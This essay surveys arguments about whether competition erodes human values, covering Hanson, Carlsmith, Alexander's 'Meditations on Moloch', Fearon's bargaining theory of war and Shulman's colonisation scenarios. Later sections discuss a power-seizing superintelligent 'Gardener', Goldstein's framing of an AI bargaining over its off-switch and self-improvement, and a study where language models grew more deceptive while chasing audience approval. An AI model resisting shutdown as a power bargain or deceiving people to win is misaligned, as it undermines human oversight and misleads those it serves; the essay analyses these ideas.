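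Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns through the kindling and leaves the thick trunks mostly untouched. His colonists ignore resources that take too long to exploit, which could include most starlight. In principle, slower settlers with other values could come later and use what was left. Hanson admits that he hardly considered such later waves, and he left out agreements between colonies. The model predicts that colonists who fall behind will rush to catch up instead of settling down, but only if they keep the preferences their ancestors had at the front of the wave.

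The number of generations matters here, as the number of periods did in the example of keepers and droppers. *Space races*, a paper from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, notes that Hanson's colonists make short hops, so selection has many generations to act. Colonists who crossed much greater distances in one flight would go through only a few generations, and competition might lead them to other strategies.

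In a later version of the argument, *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), Hanson says the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. Shulman thinks they would have to coordinate before they spread through space, after which it would no longer be feasible.

### Do consciousness, joy and kindness cost anything?

All of these scenarios assume that the things people value are a competitive disadvantage. If consciousness came with intelligence and used no extra resources, competition would give no one a reason to remove it. If kindness made a group grow even slightly faster, selection would spread it.

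In his *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, Carlsmith suggests that consciousness might belong to any mind that can model the world, model itself and reflect on its own thoughts. The winners of a long competition would need these abilities. He told Forethought that actual locusts and cancers are poor long-term competitors, though people tend to imagine the winners as a similar mindless blight. A cancer, for example, dies with the host it kills. Anything that spread across the universe against clever rivals would have to build excellent spaceships and solve new problems, so it would probably be extremely intelligent.

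Carlsmith also finds it very plausible that a digital mind could be conscious. He asks us to imagine someone whose brain turns out to be a computer made of gold. If engineers rebuilt it in silver and ran the same program, the person would behave the same way and report the same experiences for the same reasons. It would be strange if only the gold version were conscious. He acknowledges that a biological brain may not be a computer in this sense, which makes the step from brains to programs less certain.

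Even if the argument succeeds, it applies only to minds that run the same program. A faithful emulation of a human brain would have a good claim to be conscious, but competition would reward people for editing it. Bostrom's accountant changes a little with each program she rents. Nobody knows which of those changes, if any, would end her conscious experience, and her employer might have no reason to find out.

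Carlsmith is less hopeful about other things people value. Pleasure might come with getting what one wants, so successful agents would have plenty of it, but he finds this harder to believe than the equivalent claim about consciousness. Some people think beauty is just good function, as in a gazelle, but he replies that missiles also work well and are not especially beautiful. Cooperation often helps competitors, so they might keep something like friendship. But it helps them most when their partners can return the favour, and people are often unkind to the weak.

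His general reason for doubt is that qualities that usually go together can separate in extreme cases. Tall people are usually better at basketball, but the tallest person in the world is probably not the best player. If competitors pursued power hard and long enough, they might find the rare designs that have power without joy or kindness, even if the three had always gone together before. This presumption is reasonable for loosely connected qualities but weaker if one is a necessary part of the other. We don't know whether consciousness and intelligence are connected in that way.

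There may also be no single best competitor for selection to favor. Carlsmith observes that a shark would beat a gorilla in the water and lose to it on land. A highly competitive world might therefore contain a changing variety of creatures, somewhat like nature today, rather than endless copies of one machine. Variety would make it more interesting, though many of its inhabitants might still suffer.

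Carlsmith thinks competition could erode values even among very intelligent minds. If there are moral truths, such minds should be able to discover them and would perhaps want to act on them, but selection could still favor those that didn't. He imagines a branch of mathematics in which being wrong made people more powerful. Intelligent minds would tend to get the right answers, but after enough competition the survivors might be those who kept getting that one subject wrong. In the same way, competitors might understand what was good but care about it a little less in each generation, if caring slowed them down.

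## What does "Meditations on Moloch" argue?

Hanson and Bostrom wrote about competition among minds that nobody had built. *Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014) argues that the same kind of competition already shapes fisheries, clothing factories and the housing market, and that technology will remove most of what keeps it mild. Alexander, a psychiatrist, published the essay on his blog, Slate Star Codex, on 30 July 2014.

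The title refers to the second part of Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl", in which a monster called Moloch breaks open people's skulls and eats their imagination. In *What Progress Wants*, the writer Kingsnorth takes Moloch to be industrial modernity, and American empire in particular. Many readers take it to be capitalism. Alexander thinks capitalism is a large part of what Moloch represents, but not all of it. He asks who keeps a society going if everyone in it hates how it works, and answers that nobody does. Each person responds sensibly to everyone else's behaviour. He describes the result as a god to emphasise how little control anyone has over it.

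He illustrates this with an invented country that has two rules. Everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must help kill anyone who breaks a rule, criticises one or fails to enforce one. All the citizens, including the leaders, hate the system, but it is dangerous to be the first to stop. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a long reply from around the end of 2015, points out that people have families. Someone would complain over dinner, their relatives would agree instead of killing them, and the agreement would spread from house to house. This works as long as none of the relatives is an informer.

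### The fish farms

Alexander took his clearest example from a critique of libertarianism he had written earlier. A thousand separately owned fish farms share a lake. In clean water each would earn $1,000 a month, but one farm's waste costs every farm, including that one, $1 a month. If they all pollute, each earns nothing. A filter that stops one farm's waste costs $300 a month, so if every owner runs one, each earns $700.

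Then an owner named Steve switches his filter off. He saves $300 and loses $1 to his own waste, so he now earns $999, while everyone else earns $699. His neighbours notice and start to copy him:

| Farms without filters | Profit with a filter | Profit without a filter | Total profit on the lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $700 | – | $700,000 |
| 1 | $699 | $999 | $699,300 |
| 300 | $400 | $700 | $490,000 |
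| 700 | $0 | $300 | $210,000 |
| 1,000 | – | $0 | $0 |

An owner who switches off a filter gains $299 a month, however many farms are already polluting, and the other 999 owners lose $999 in total. Once more than 300 farms are polluting, even the polluters earn less than they did when everyone filtered, but none of them can gain by turning their filter back on alone. Once more than 700 are polluting, the owners who still run filters lose money every month and will eventually go bankrupt, however public-spirited they are.

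The owners could sign a pact to run their filters. But each owner would do best if he stayed out while all the others signed. In the story, an owner named Mike leaves the pact, and the others then leave too.

Nintil proposes a contract that takes effect only if all thousand owners sign it, after which a court fines anyone who switches off his filter. An owner who signs earns $700 if everyone else signs too, and refusing guarantees nothing better than the present zero. But any single owner can refuse to sign until the others pay him. If each of them pays an amount *P*, he earns $700 + 999*P* and they each earn $700 − *P*. Total profit stays the same, but all thousand owners could try this at once. Nintil would let the court decide whether the owner had any right to pollute.

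The two writers' positions are fairly close here. Alexander defines government loosely, as agreements plus a way to enforce them, and a court that can fine polluters fits that definition. A reader of Nintil's post similarly argued that the fishers who manage Canada's Port Lameron Harbour fishery themselves use a form of coercion, because they actively defend their waters against outsiders. The disagreement matters more between states, or between AI systems owned by rival states, where there may be no court to go to.

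Nintil objects more generally that Alexander assumes people are completely selfish, and that many of his traps would disappear if they were 95 percent selfish. In the fish farm example, suppose an owner minds a neighbour's loss of a dollar as much as losing five cents himself. Switching off his filter gains him $299 and does $999 of harm, which bothers him as much as losing about $50, so he still switches it off. He would keep it on only if he valued a neighbour's dollar at about 30 cents or more. If the same waste harmed 10,000 farms, five cents would be enough to make him keep the filter on, though people may care less about each stranger in a larger group.

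A little unselfishness may help more by making people willing to set up rules and punish those who break them. Nintil also cites an experiment in which prisoners often cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma, and notes that most real dilemmas are repeated.

### From one sacrifice to all of them

Alexander gives fourteen examples of multipolar traps, including arms races, sweatshops and the spread of farming. In each, competitors who sacrifice something for an advantage do better, and the others copy them or disappear. Everyone ends up about where they started relative to their rivals. Then another chance to gain an advantage this way comes up, and Alexander thinks the process continues until there is nothing left to sacrifice.

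One example is a fable about rats that reach an empty island with plenty of food. They have time to make art until their descendants fill the island. Then one sect gives up art to spend more time looking for food. It loses slightly fewer of its young each generation, and eventually no rat makes art. Rats that chose to have fewer young or saved nuts for later would die out in the same way.

Alexander grants that in the last four examples (education, science, corporate subsidies and the US Congress) competition is too weak to ruin anyone, but it still blocks improvements that most people want. For example, scientists might all prefer stricter statistical methods, while each has reason to keep using looser ones that produce more exciting results. These cases fit the principle poorly because nobody is driven to subsistence and the competitors are not giving up more and more. Nintil complains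 that the essay fails to distinguish between bad incentives, ignorance, irrationality and the flaws of human biology. Carlsmith objects that the essay merges two different problems.

### What holds competition back

If the principle were the whole story, people would already have lost everything they value. Alexander gives four reasons why they haven't.

One limit on competition is spare resources. When a dead whale sinks to the ocean floor, the animals that find it have more food than they can eat, so for a while they needn't compete. Alexander thinks people have had a similar surplus since the Industrial Revolution, a period he calls the "dream time", a name he borrows from Hanson.

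Physical limits are another restraint on competition. Slaves who got no food or sleep would do less work, so even an owner who cared only about profit would stop short of the worst cruelty. Alexander goes further and cites the historian John Moes, who thought the brutal slavery of the American South was probably inefficient and that owners would have earned more by paying slaves and letting them buy their freedom. Nintil replies that most economic historians now side with Robert Fogel, who found Southern slavery efficient. If Fogel is right, physical limits allowed enormous cruelty, and slavery ended for other reasons.

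Competitors also often have to please people to win. A coffee plantation in Ethiopia can't let its coffee get too bad, or Americans will stop buying it. It also can't treat its workers too badly while they have other jobs to go to. Politicians have to please people because they need votes. Alexander considers this one of civilisation's great achievements, but fragile. If the growers found a pesticide that raised their yields and secretly made customers ill, they would have a reason to use it until someone found out.

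The last restraint in "Meditations on Moloch" is coordination, meaning any rules that people can enforce on one another. Laws are the obvious example, but students who shun cheaters are also enforcing a rule, on a small scale.

### Why technology would loosen the restraints

Physical limits are the easiest for technology to remove. Drugs can keep a worker awake, and a robot needs no sleep. Technology would also remove limits on reproduction. Alexander discusses Quiverfull, a movement of Christians who try to have as many children as possible. Some members calculated that if they started as 2 percent of the population and had eight children per couple while everyone else had two, they would make up half the population within three generations. But by their own account, 80 percent of very religious children leave the church as adults. At that rate, a couple with eight children would keep 1.6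 of them on average, too few to replace the parents. Minds that could copy themselves wouldn't have this problem, because each copy would start with the original's beliefs. Copying would also use up the spare resources, in the way Hanson described.

Companies and politicians need to please people only while people have something to offer. If robots pick the coffee, the plantation no longer has to attract workers, and workers without wages can't buy coffee. Alexander expects that if machines could do everything people do, most people would have nothing companies need. He developed this idea in a later essay, "Ascended Economy?". People would still have votes, but he thinks better propaganda could make it easier for politicians to win those votes without serving voters.

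He is less sure about coordination, because technology can help people organise as well as compete. The internet lets strangers start a political movement, but it also lets them build markets that no government can trace. He expects people to regret those markets after enough disasters involving weapons bought there. Coordination requires those who enforce the rules to be stronger than those who break them. A superintelligence could be more powerful than everyone else combined, and then no agreement among the others would bind it.

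### The Gardener

The essay appeared in the same month as Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and Alexander draws on the book for its account of copied minds and for a way out of destructive competition. He was also answering the philosopher Nick Land, who welcomed runaway technological competition. Land used "Gnon", the reversed initials of "Nature or Nature's God", as a name for the natural laws under which some societies prosper and others fail. According to Alexander, Land thinks a society that spends its resources on people who can't survive alone defies those laws and will eventually fall.

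Alexander agrees that kindness is a disadvantage in competition, but he doesn't think that is a reason to give it up. Evolution produced wasps whose young eat living caterpillars from the inside, so winning is little evidence that something is good. Giving in to competition wouldn't save anyone either, because a society that made every sacrifice would still face rivals looking for something else to sacrifice. He also thinks Land missed the *orthogonality thesis*, Bostrom's claim that great intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, which means the winners might be brilliant and still pursue nothing we would recognise as worthwhile.

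Another blogger, Warg Franklin, hoped that a small society under strong central authority could wall itself off and keep its values. Alexander found this tempting but thought it would fail. Outsiders would still have armies, diseases, ideas and cheaper goods, and the society would have to either spend more and more on keeping them out or start competing itself.

Alexander concludes that only a power with no competitors beyond its control could protect human values. He calls it a "Gardener", because a gardener decides what grows and pulls up whatever would choke the rest. *Superintelligence* suggested that one might arise if the first machine able to improve its own design pulled so far ahead that it could permanently suppress every rival. If it shared human values, people could go on making art and looking after one another without the risk of losing to someone who didn't. If it had some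 arbitrary goal instead, it would destroy everything they cared about.

The Gardener is a singleton, and Alexander admits that concentrated power carries the risk of another Stalin. The argument's weakest step is from the claim that a wall around one society would fail to the claim that one mind must rule everything. Several powers that could inspect one another and punish cheating might also prevent destructive competition, and Nintil prefers a world with many overlapping institutions, each looking after its own lake or street. Alexander doubts such arrangements because institutions compete too, so governments that rescue companies from a trap can fall into traps with other governments.

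### Why so much survived

In December 2019 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Moloch Hasn't Won*, went through the essay's fourteen examples and found that the real situation was better than the essay described in all of them except Congress. Growers don't keep poisoning the coffee, most people die of something other than cancer, local governments constantly pass rules that businesses dislike, and scientists have begun to expose bad statistics and raise their standards.

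Mowshowitz thinks gloomy readers assume something close to *perfect competition*, a market with many buyers and sellers, identical products, free entry, full information and no transport costs. Such competition forces the price down to what it costs to make one more unit, so sellers can't afford to be generous. Few real markets are like this. A café with regular customers can charge a little more than the one next door and spend the difference on better wages.

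Alexander could accept most of the list, since he had named four things that hold competition back. He would have more trouble with Mowshowitz's observation that people had plenty of things worth having even before they escaped Malthusian conditions. Peasants near subsistence still had festivals and songs, so the spare resources of the past two centuries can't be the only reason such things survived.

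Nintil cites studies on whether countries keep weakening their regulations to compete for investment. These found no such race to the bottom in air pollution or environmental certification, but another study found some evidence of one in employment protection. Companies also differ from rats on an island because their managers can see a shortage coming and prepare for it.

Neither critic extends this optimism to very powerful AI. Mowshowitz concedes that the usual defences would fail against it, and Nintil sets aside both AI of this kind and copied minds. They make a good case that Alexander exaggerated the danger in existing markets, but they mostly do not address his forecast.

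### Competition that needs rest

Alexander returned to the question in *Studies On Slack* (May 2020), which argues that very intense competition can be bad even at producing winners. He imagines a planet of blind animals that could evolve an eye in three steps, each adding one part. Each part makes an animal need 1 percent more food and is useless without the other two. Under total competition, the first animal with one part starves, and the species stays blind forever. If competition is looser, a few of these animals may survive long enough for their descendants to evolve the other two. He calls this looseness "slack", a term he took from Mowshowitz.

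A species can't simply decide to compete less, since an individual that held back would lose to one that didn't. Alexander describes an experiment in which scientists killed off any group of insects that grew too large, hoping to breed insects with smaller families, but the insects evolved to eat one another's young instead.

Alexander thinks restraint can evolve when competition has two layers and the outer one sets rules for the inner one. A cell that multiplies without limit does well for itself but kills the body, so bodies have evolved immune systems that destroy such cells. Companies do something similar when they reward workers for making good products instead of for office politics. The American retailer Sears did the reverse under its chief executive Eddie Lampert, making its departments trade with one another as if they were separate firms. Alexander reports that this worked very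 badly and helped bring the company down.

This helps explain why so much cooperation exists in a competitive world. It is less reassuring about whether what people value will survive, because the outer layer of competition favours whatever helps the group win. The outermost competitors, such as states or colonies in space, also have no larger group above them to set the rules. One reader objected that slack gives a species time to change but doesn't steer it towards a useful trait such as an eye, and most changes lead to nothing useful.

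### Ordinary markets and unlimited competition

Much of the 2014 essay applies to ordinary markets. The fish-farm trap requires only that most of the harm from each polluter's waste falls on others and that nobody can enforce an agreement to limit it. Economists have long used the same reasoning to justify pollution laws. A company that pays for something its rivals skip usually earns less, unless customers or workers reward it.

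But a company can earn less and still stay in business. A clothing company that keeps 10 percent of its revenue as profit can spend 2 percent on safer factories and survive, but one with a 1 percent margin can't. Alexander's claim that *every* value will eventually be lost requires margins that thin almost everywhere, for a very long time. It also requires that competitors always have something to gain by sacrificing another value, and that they never manage to enforce a rule against it. Real economies have rarely met all these conditions, though cheap copying of minds, as in Hanson's economy, would bring an economy closer to meeting them.

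### How the word spread

The name caught on quickly among people who worried about AI. An early LessWrong post, *Moloch*, said that the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, might do some research on the idea. By 2023 the name had reached a much larger audience. A podcast in which the physicist Max Tegmark and Lex Fridman discussed the call to slow down AI development prompted Arkimedz's *Understanding Moloch* (2023), a personal blog post. "Moloch" had come up so often that the blogger decided to find out what it meant.

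"Moloch" has since become a loose label for many kinds of harmful competition. Mogi, in *AI, Moloch, and the race to the bottom*, applies it to addictive social media, nuclear arsenals and the race to build dangerous AI. In *Moloch's Bargain* (October 2025), El and Zou trained language models to win over simulated audiences. A 6.3 percent rise in sales came with 14 percent more deceptive marketing, and a 7.5 percent rise in social media engagement came with 188.6 percent more disinformation, even when the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. This result resembles Alexander's example of coffee growers with a hidden pesticide, since the models did better by pleasing an audience without serving it. Unlike real people, though, the simulated audiences couldn't sue or warn their friends.

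People now apply the name and the reasoning behind it to the AI companies themselves. In September 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, released a podcast episode titled *Visualizing Moloch*, about a short film on the AI race. Others describe the trap without using the name. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff: "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race."

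The software engineer Sean Goedecke wrote in 2026 that the head of every well-known AI lab had read Alexander and been influenced by him. He gives no evidence for this broad claim, but he identifies a problem for anyone who hopes to build the Gardener. AI companies run each model as thousands of separate copies. If the copies have interests of their own, they can fall into the same traps as people, however intelligent they are. Even if they have none, the people who give them instructions are still competing. Goedecke sees two ways out, but thinks companies are building neither. One is a single AI far more powerful than any other. The other is copies that regard themselves as one being, like the members of Shulman's superorganisms.

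## Are races, selection and failed bargains the same problem?

Alexander's essay "Meditations on Moloch" merges two problems, as Carlsmith complained in his talk "Can goodness compete?", and they need different solutions. The fish farmers in the essay would all welcome a rule that made everyone filter their waste. The rats on the island may not all welcome a rule that protected art, because the sect that gave up art may never have cared about it. In that case, the sect has lost nothing by the time its descendants fill the island, and it has no reason to want art back.

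The fish farmers are in a *negative-sum race*, a competition that leaves every participant worse off than they would be under an available alternative. The other problem Carlsmith describes is that decent competitors may be at a disadvantage even when nobody is wasting anything, because their rivals can do things that they can't or won't copy. A third problem is bargaining failure, which political scientists have studied as a cause of war.

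Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about races because nobody wants them to continue. If someone finds a way to make promises credible, the competitors will want to use it, and better technology may help. He admits that this is harder than it sounds.

### Copying a rival's strategy

Carlsmith's harder problem starts from what mathematicians call a strategy-stealing argument. Suppose the second player in noughts and crosses had a sure way to win. The first player could put a mark anywhere and then use the same method as if playing second, since an extra mark never hurts. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player can't have a sure way to win.

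Paul Christiano (2019) applies the idea to AI in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. He assumes that for any strategy an AI with bad goals could use to influence the distant future, a group of people with similar resources could use an equivalent one and gain about as much "flexible influence". Flexible influence is power that its holders can later use for whatever they turn out to want.

Carlsmith illustrates the assumption with someone who wants as much happiness as possible and an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. Both need energy, factories and probably weapons. They can behave identically until the end, when one makes happy minds and the other makes paperclips. People wouldn't have to do the work themselves. A parent who hires a security guard doesn't need to be strong, and people with capable AI systems working for them could compete for what they value without being as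 fast or clever as their rivals.

The computer engineer Wei Dai doubted that copying would be enough, because people tend to care less about the distant future than an AI with a long-term goal might. Suppose that people own 90 percent of the world's wealth and invest a tenth of it for the long run, while such an AI owns the other 10 percent and invests all of it. The AI then has slightly more invested than people do. Christiano saw this as a one-time advantage, after which both sides would grow equally fast. Dai replied that a one-time advantage could still deprive people of much of what the universe has to offer.

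Dai also thought that keeping an AI obedient conflicted with making it competitive. An AI that follows its owner's wishes may also act on her mistakes, and she may be unable to approve a strategy that she can't understand. Christiano answered that the owner's wish could be as broad as "make me money" while leaving her in control of the company and its profits. Dai objected that Christiano's earlier proposals gave AI systems much narrower instructions, such as scheduling an appointment. Narrow instructions are easier to check, but they give the AI less room to compete.

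### Rivals that want growth for its own sake

Agents with *power-maximising values* treat growth and resources as ends in themselves. Carlsmith calls them "locusts", though he told his audience he regretted using a word that made them sound like pests. They are the rivals he worries about most, because nobody who wants resources for something else can fully copy them.

Suppose two civilisations, one that wants happy people and one that wants paperclips, are spreading through a region of 100 galaxies. Each reaches 50 and burns 40 as fuel, because it would fall behind if it burned fewer. That leaves each with ten galaxies to use for what it wants. Both would gain from a treaty to travel more slowly, which would let each keep all 50.

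If the paperclip makers were instead locusts that wanted only to spread as fast as possible, they would have no use for the galaxies that a treaty would save, so slowing down would be a pure loss to them. The other civilisation could offer them something they wanted, such as energy or territory, but they would use it to grow. They might obey a treaty if someone stronger existed and threatened them, but that would restrain them without giving them an outcome they preferred.

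Carlsmith's example depends on a rival that values burning galaxies, or the speed gained by burning them. An agent that instead wanted to *own* as many galaxies as possible for as long as possible could willingly sign a treaty against burning them.

In the discussion after the talk, he conceded that choosing such a convenient opponent was slightly unfair. The assumption only has to hold against values that competition actually produces, not against every imaginable set. But he thinks competition may push agents toward the locust's values even if no one designs them that way. A company whose managers want growth only as a means to something else will sometimes stop to spend the proceeds. If a rival's managers have come to want growth itself, they never stop, and their company becomes a larger share of the economy.

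### Other disadvantages of decent values

Power-maximising values are an extreme case, and Carlsmith lists several more ordinary ways in which copying could fail. An agent with the firm rule against lying and stealing mentioned earlier would not copy a strategy that required either. The most effective strategy might also involve suffering or tyranny, and using it would then destroy some of what a good agent was competing to protect. Liberal countries have done well for about a century, but Carlsmith considers that a small sample of the political systems that might be possible.

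Good agents may also have more to defend. If they care about biological human beings, they must protect bodies that need air and food, while an AI with other goals doesn't have to. They may spend resources to ensure that their successors share their values, while a rival that doesn't care what its successors want can use those resources elsewhere. Some values may be easier to persuade people of than others. And an agent that considers whether its plan is cruel may lose to one that doesn't, even if the second agent would be horrified to learn that its own plan was cruel.

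These disadvantages differ in how long they last, which mattered so much for the keepers and droppers. Protecting people on one planet might take a small, fixed amount of resources from a civilisation that owned a galaxy. Refusing to exploit workers could be a disadvantage in every factory and every generation. Even a one-time disadvantage could matter if it was large enough to lose a war.

People who work on AI safety use the term "alignment tax" for the extra burden of making a system do what its owners intend. Carlsmith separates this from the burden of the intentions themselves, which would remain even if the alignment tax were zero.

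### How a bargain can fail

War destroys things the two sides could have divided between them. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational leaders would choose it.

Suppose that states A and B dispute a territory worth 100. War would cost each side 20, and A would win with probability 0.6. Fighting would give A an average of 0.6 × 100 − 20 = 40 and B an average of 0.4 × 100 − 20 = 20. Both therefore prefer any split that gives A more than 40 and less than 80 to war. If *p* is A's chance of winning and *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> are the two sides' costs as shares of the territory's value, the acceptable range for A's share runs from *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. The width of this range is the total cost of the war, so a more destructive war widens the range of splits both sides would accept.

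The calculation assumes that neither side enjoys gambling with its survival and that the prize can be divided. Fearon thinks the second assumption is usually safe, because states can add money or other concessions to a deal. Rivals can also hold a lottery for something they can't split, as Mafia bosses have done with construction contracts.

A deal can still fail if the two sides disagree about who would win. Suppose A believes its chance is 0.9, while B believes A's chance is only 0.3. A expects 0.9 × 100 − 20 = 70 from war, and B expects 0.7 × 100 − 20 = 50. Neither will accept less than it expects from war, so their demands add up to 120, and there is only 100 to divide. Mild overconfidence wouldn't prevent a deal, because with these costs the two sides' estimates of their own chances must add up to more than 1.4 before no split is acceptable to both.

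The two sides could in principle avoid the war by sharing what they know, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan had better intelligence and knew more about its own recently reformed army. Its leaders couldn't convince Russia by announcing this, because Russia had no reason to believe them, and explaining their plan of attack would have made it less likely to work.

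In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein expects this kind of misjudgement to be especially likely between people and AI systems with comparable power. An AI's exam scores don't show how likely it is to win a war, and nobody has fought a war between people and AIs before. The two sides might also draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Some people may never consider that they could negotiate with an AI, and would then treat their own victory as certain.

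### Promises that nobody can enforce

War can also happen when both sides agree about their chances. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would each like to live in peace but would rather shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can believe the other's promise not to shoot. Repeated meetings don't help, as they do in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, because a dead gunslinger can't retaliate.

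In the territory example, suppose that A would win with probability 0.85 if it struck first but only 0.35 if B did. A needs at least 65 to accept peace and B needs at least 45, so no split of the 100 satisfies both. Fearon doubts that this has often caused a war by itself, since European states lived peacefully with the same weapons before July 1914. He thinks a first-strike advantage more often narrows the range of workable deals and makes other problems harder to solve.

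A change in the balance of power can be just as dangerous. Suppose the territory yields 100 this year and 100 next year, and a war now would decide who gets both. A would win with probability 0.3 today but 0.9 next year. If B attacks now, it can expect 0.7 × 200 = 140, minus the 20 it loses by fighting, or 120. If it waits, A can credibly offer it at most this year's 100, because next year B would be too weak to gain by fighting and A could take everything. B therefore attacks. Both would have done better under a peace that gave B 70 and A 30 each year, since B would get 140 instead of 120 and A 60 instead of 40. But B can't trust A to keep that agreement, because A would gain by breaking it next year.

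Fearon calls this a *commitment problem*. The declining state fears the peace terms it will later have to accept, even if it doesn't expect its neighbour to attack. He thinks such fears helped make German leaders willing to risk war in 1914, when Russia's army was growing.

Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found the same mechanism in several kinds of conflict: a large, rapid shift in power undermines a deal that both sides would otherwise keep. He thinks this explains long wars better than misjudged strength does, because fighters usually learn a great deal about each other in the first few years, yet of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 39 lasted at least ten years. Learning more about Hitler's aims also made Britain more willing to fight him, because its leaders saw that they were unwilling to give him enough to satisfy him.

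Goldstein applies this to disputes over an AI's off-switch or its right to improve itself. If people and an AI compromise on a little self-improvement, the AI becomes a little more powerful and can demand more next time. If the AI accepts an off-switch, it becomes weaker and may get worse terms later. A stable compromise is difficult because the two sides are negotiating over the balance of power itself.

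### Three problems and their remedies

Races and failed bargains are closely related. The fish farmers pollute and the gunslingers shoot because neither group can enforce a promise. But in a race, the damage comes from what everyone does while competing, even if no one ever fights. War can also result from a misjudgement, without any race.

An arms race can even cause a war. Powell points out that states pay for weapons in peacetime. If a state has to spend 3 units a year indefinitely to deter a neighbour, it may prefer to spend 20 once on a war it expects to win.

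Selection differs from both because the side that benefits may have no wish to stop it:

| | Do all parties prefer another available outcome? | Would an enforceable agreement cure it? | What remedy fits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Negative-sum race** | Yes | Yes | Common limits, with inspection and penalties |
| **Selection against costly values** | Not necessarily; the winners may prefer what is happening | Only if it restrains the competitors who are gaining, who may have no reason to sign | Make the values cheaper to keep, prevent power-maximising rivals from arising, or limit their growth |
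| **Bargaining failure** | Yes | Yes, if the obstacle is mistrust; if the sides misjudge their strength, they must first agree on the odds | Credible information and binding commitments |

Real cases often belong in more than one row. Most companies in an industry might be caught in a race, wanting to stop working their staff so hard, while one rival is run by people who never valued free time and would gain from continuing. An agreement would help the others only if it also bound that rival.

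The remedies for selection are also more dangerous than those for races and failed bargains. A treaty among willing parties gives each of them something, but preventing a kind of agent from arising or growing requires power over those who would create or become it. Carlsmith compares this to the Greek myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him.

### Peace while one side disappears

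Better bargaining would end the races and the avoidable wars, but it could leave selection unchanged. The territory example shows this if A now represents the keepers, who spend part of their income on leisure, and B represents the droppers, who spend everything on growth.

Suppose they always know each other's strength, never fight, and split the difference whenever they negotiate. At first A would win a war with probability 0.6, so the acceptable range for its share is 40 to 80, and it receives 60. B then grows faster than A for some decades, and A's chance of winning falls to 0.3. The range is now 10 to 50, and A receives 30. A has lost half its territory, even though both sides were right to avoid war each time.

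Goldstein cites later work by Fearon in which rational parties can often keep bargaining if power shifts gradually, because the declining side never loses enough in one step to justify a war. Sudden shifts are more likely to start one. Slow selection may therefore be the most compatible with peace, because the keepers give up a little at each negotiation and never reach a point where fighting is worthwhile.

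A permanent agreement could prevent this. While A was still strong, it could insist on keeping half the territory for ever, and B would prefer that to a war. If both could bind their successors, A's share would be safe however fast B grew. So the claim that bargaining can't stop selection is too strong. A bargain can stop it by fixing shares or limiting growth in advance, but if the shares always reflect current strength, the side that grows stronger will get more.

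Even a permanent border wouldn't cover land that nobody had claimed yet, such as distant stars. It also wouldn't prevent some of A's own people from giving up leisure and gradually outgrowing their neighbours, so A would need domestic rules as well as a foreign treaty.

### Growing first and spending later

Shulman gave the most detailed hopeful reply on his blog, Reflective Disequilibrium (2012). He imagined two civilisations that begin colonising an empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with rich, happy lives, while the Locusts want only to expand. He argued that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive as the Locusts, because they could expand at nearly full speed and put off creating happy lives until they had reached the most distant accessible galaxies.

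The extra burden would be tiny. Each Eudaimonian ship would need a vast store of technical information anyway, and instructions to create happy lives later might add one part in a billion to it. Fuel, shielding and machinery make up most of a ship, so Shulman guessed that the instructions might slow it by one part in a trillion. Over ten billion light years, the Eudaimonians would fall behind by a hundredth of a light year and, travelling at close to the speed of light, would arrive about four days late.

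Cosmic expansion carries distant galaxies out of reach, so the contest ends before this delay of a trillionth can add up enough to decide it. If territory were unlimited, the delay eventually would. Error correction would also make it unlikely that a Eudaimonian ship turned into a Locust one by accident.

Burning resources for speed is a more serious problem. If burning whole galaxies made ships 1 percent faster, the Locusts would gain a lead of 100 million light years over a distance of 10 billion. Shulman therefore expects the Eudaimonians to burn resources too, at first, wherever they would gain more than they burned. They would stop as the remaining territory ran out, because extra speed would no longer gain them anything. How much survives depends on how much speed burning resources adds, which nobody knows.

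In a comment on the post, Hanson accepted that patient colonists could do this if they controlled a large part of the initial frontier, but he thought it would take great foresight and self-control. The reply was that programming patience into a ship is a different problem from finding a patient human. Shulman also doubted that anyone would bother to launch pure Locusts, because a launch would need enormous resources and ships that only copy themselves would do little to excite backers. This is a better reason to doubt that people would build Locusts deliberately than to doubt that values would gradually drift towards those of Locusts.

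The Eudaimonians must also defend the galaxies they reach. Suppose each side holds 50 galaxies and the Locusts put everything into weapons. If one unit of defence stops 100 units of attack, the Eudaimonians can protect themselves with the resources of half a galaxy and use the rest for happy lives. If one unit of defence stops only one unit of attack, they need all 50 galaxies for defence and can never stop arming. Carlsmith argues that arms control wouldn't save them if their enemies like building weapons. Fearon's model has the same exception, since he argues that war is always wasteful unless states enjoy fighting for its own sake.

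Distance helps defenders somewhat. A laser fired from the Andromeda galaxy, about 2.5 million light years away, would have to be aimed using light that was already 2.5 million years old, and its beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive, so it would miss anything that had changed course in the meantime. Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) quotes an argument that invasion ships must also carry fuel to slow down when they arrive, because they can't count on finding equipment there to stop them, and then more fuel to accelerate that fuel.

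Carlsmith is surprised by how confident people are about kinds of war that nobody has fought. One commenter on his talk gave an 80 percent chance that defence has the advantage, and so expected unrestrained Locusts to destroy about 20 percent of the future's value. The commenter mentioned possible exceptions, such as a way to make empty space itself collapse, which might let a small group destroy everything. Shulman offered a partial answer to weaker threats, arguing that colonists who couldn't hold a star system for trillions of years could still quickly use its resources to create the lives they wanted.

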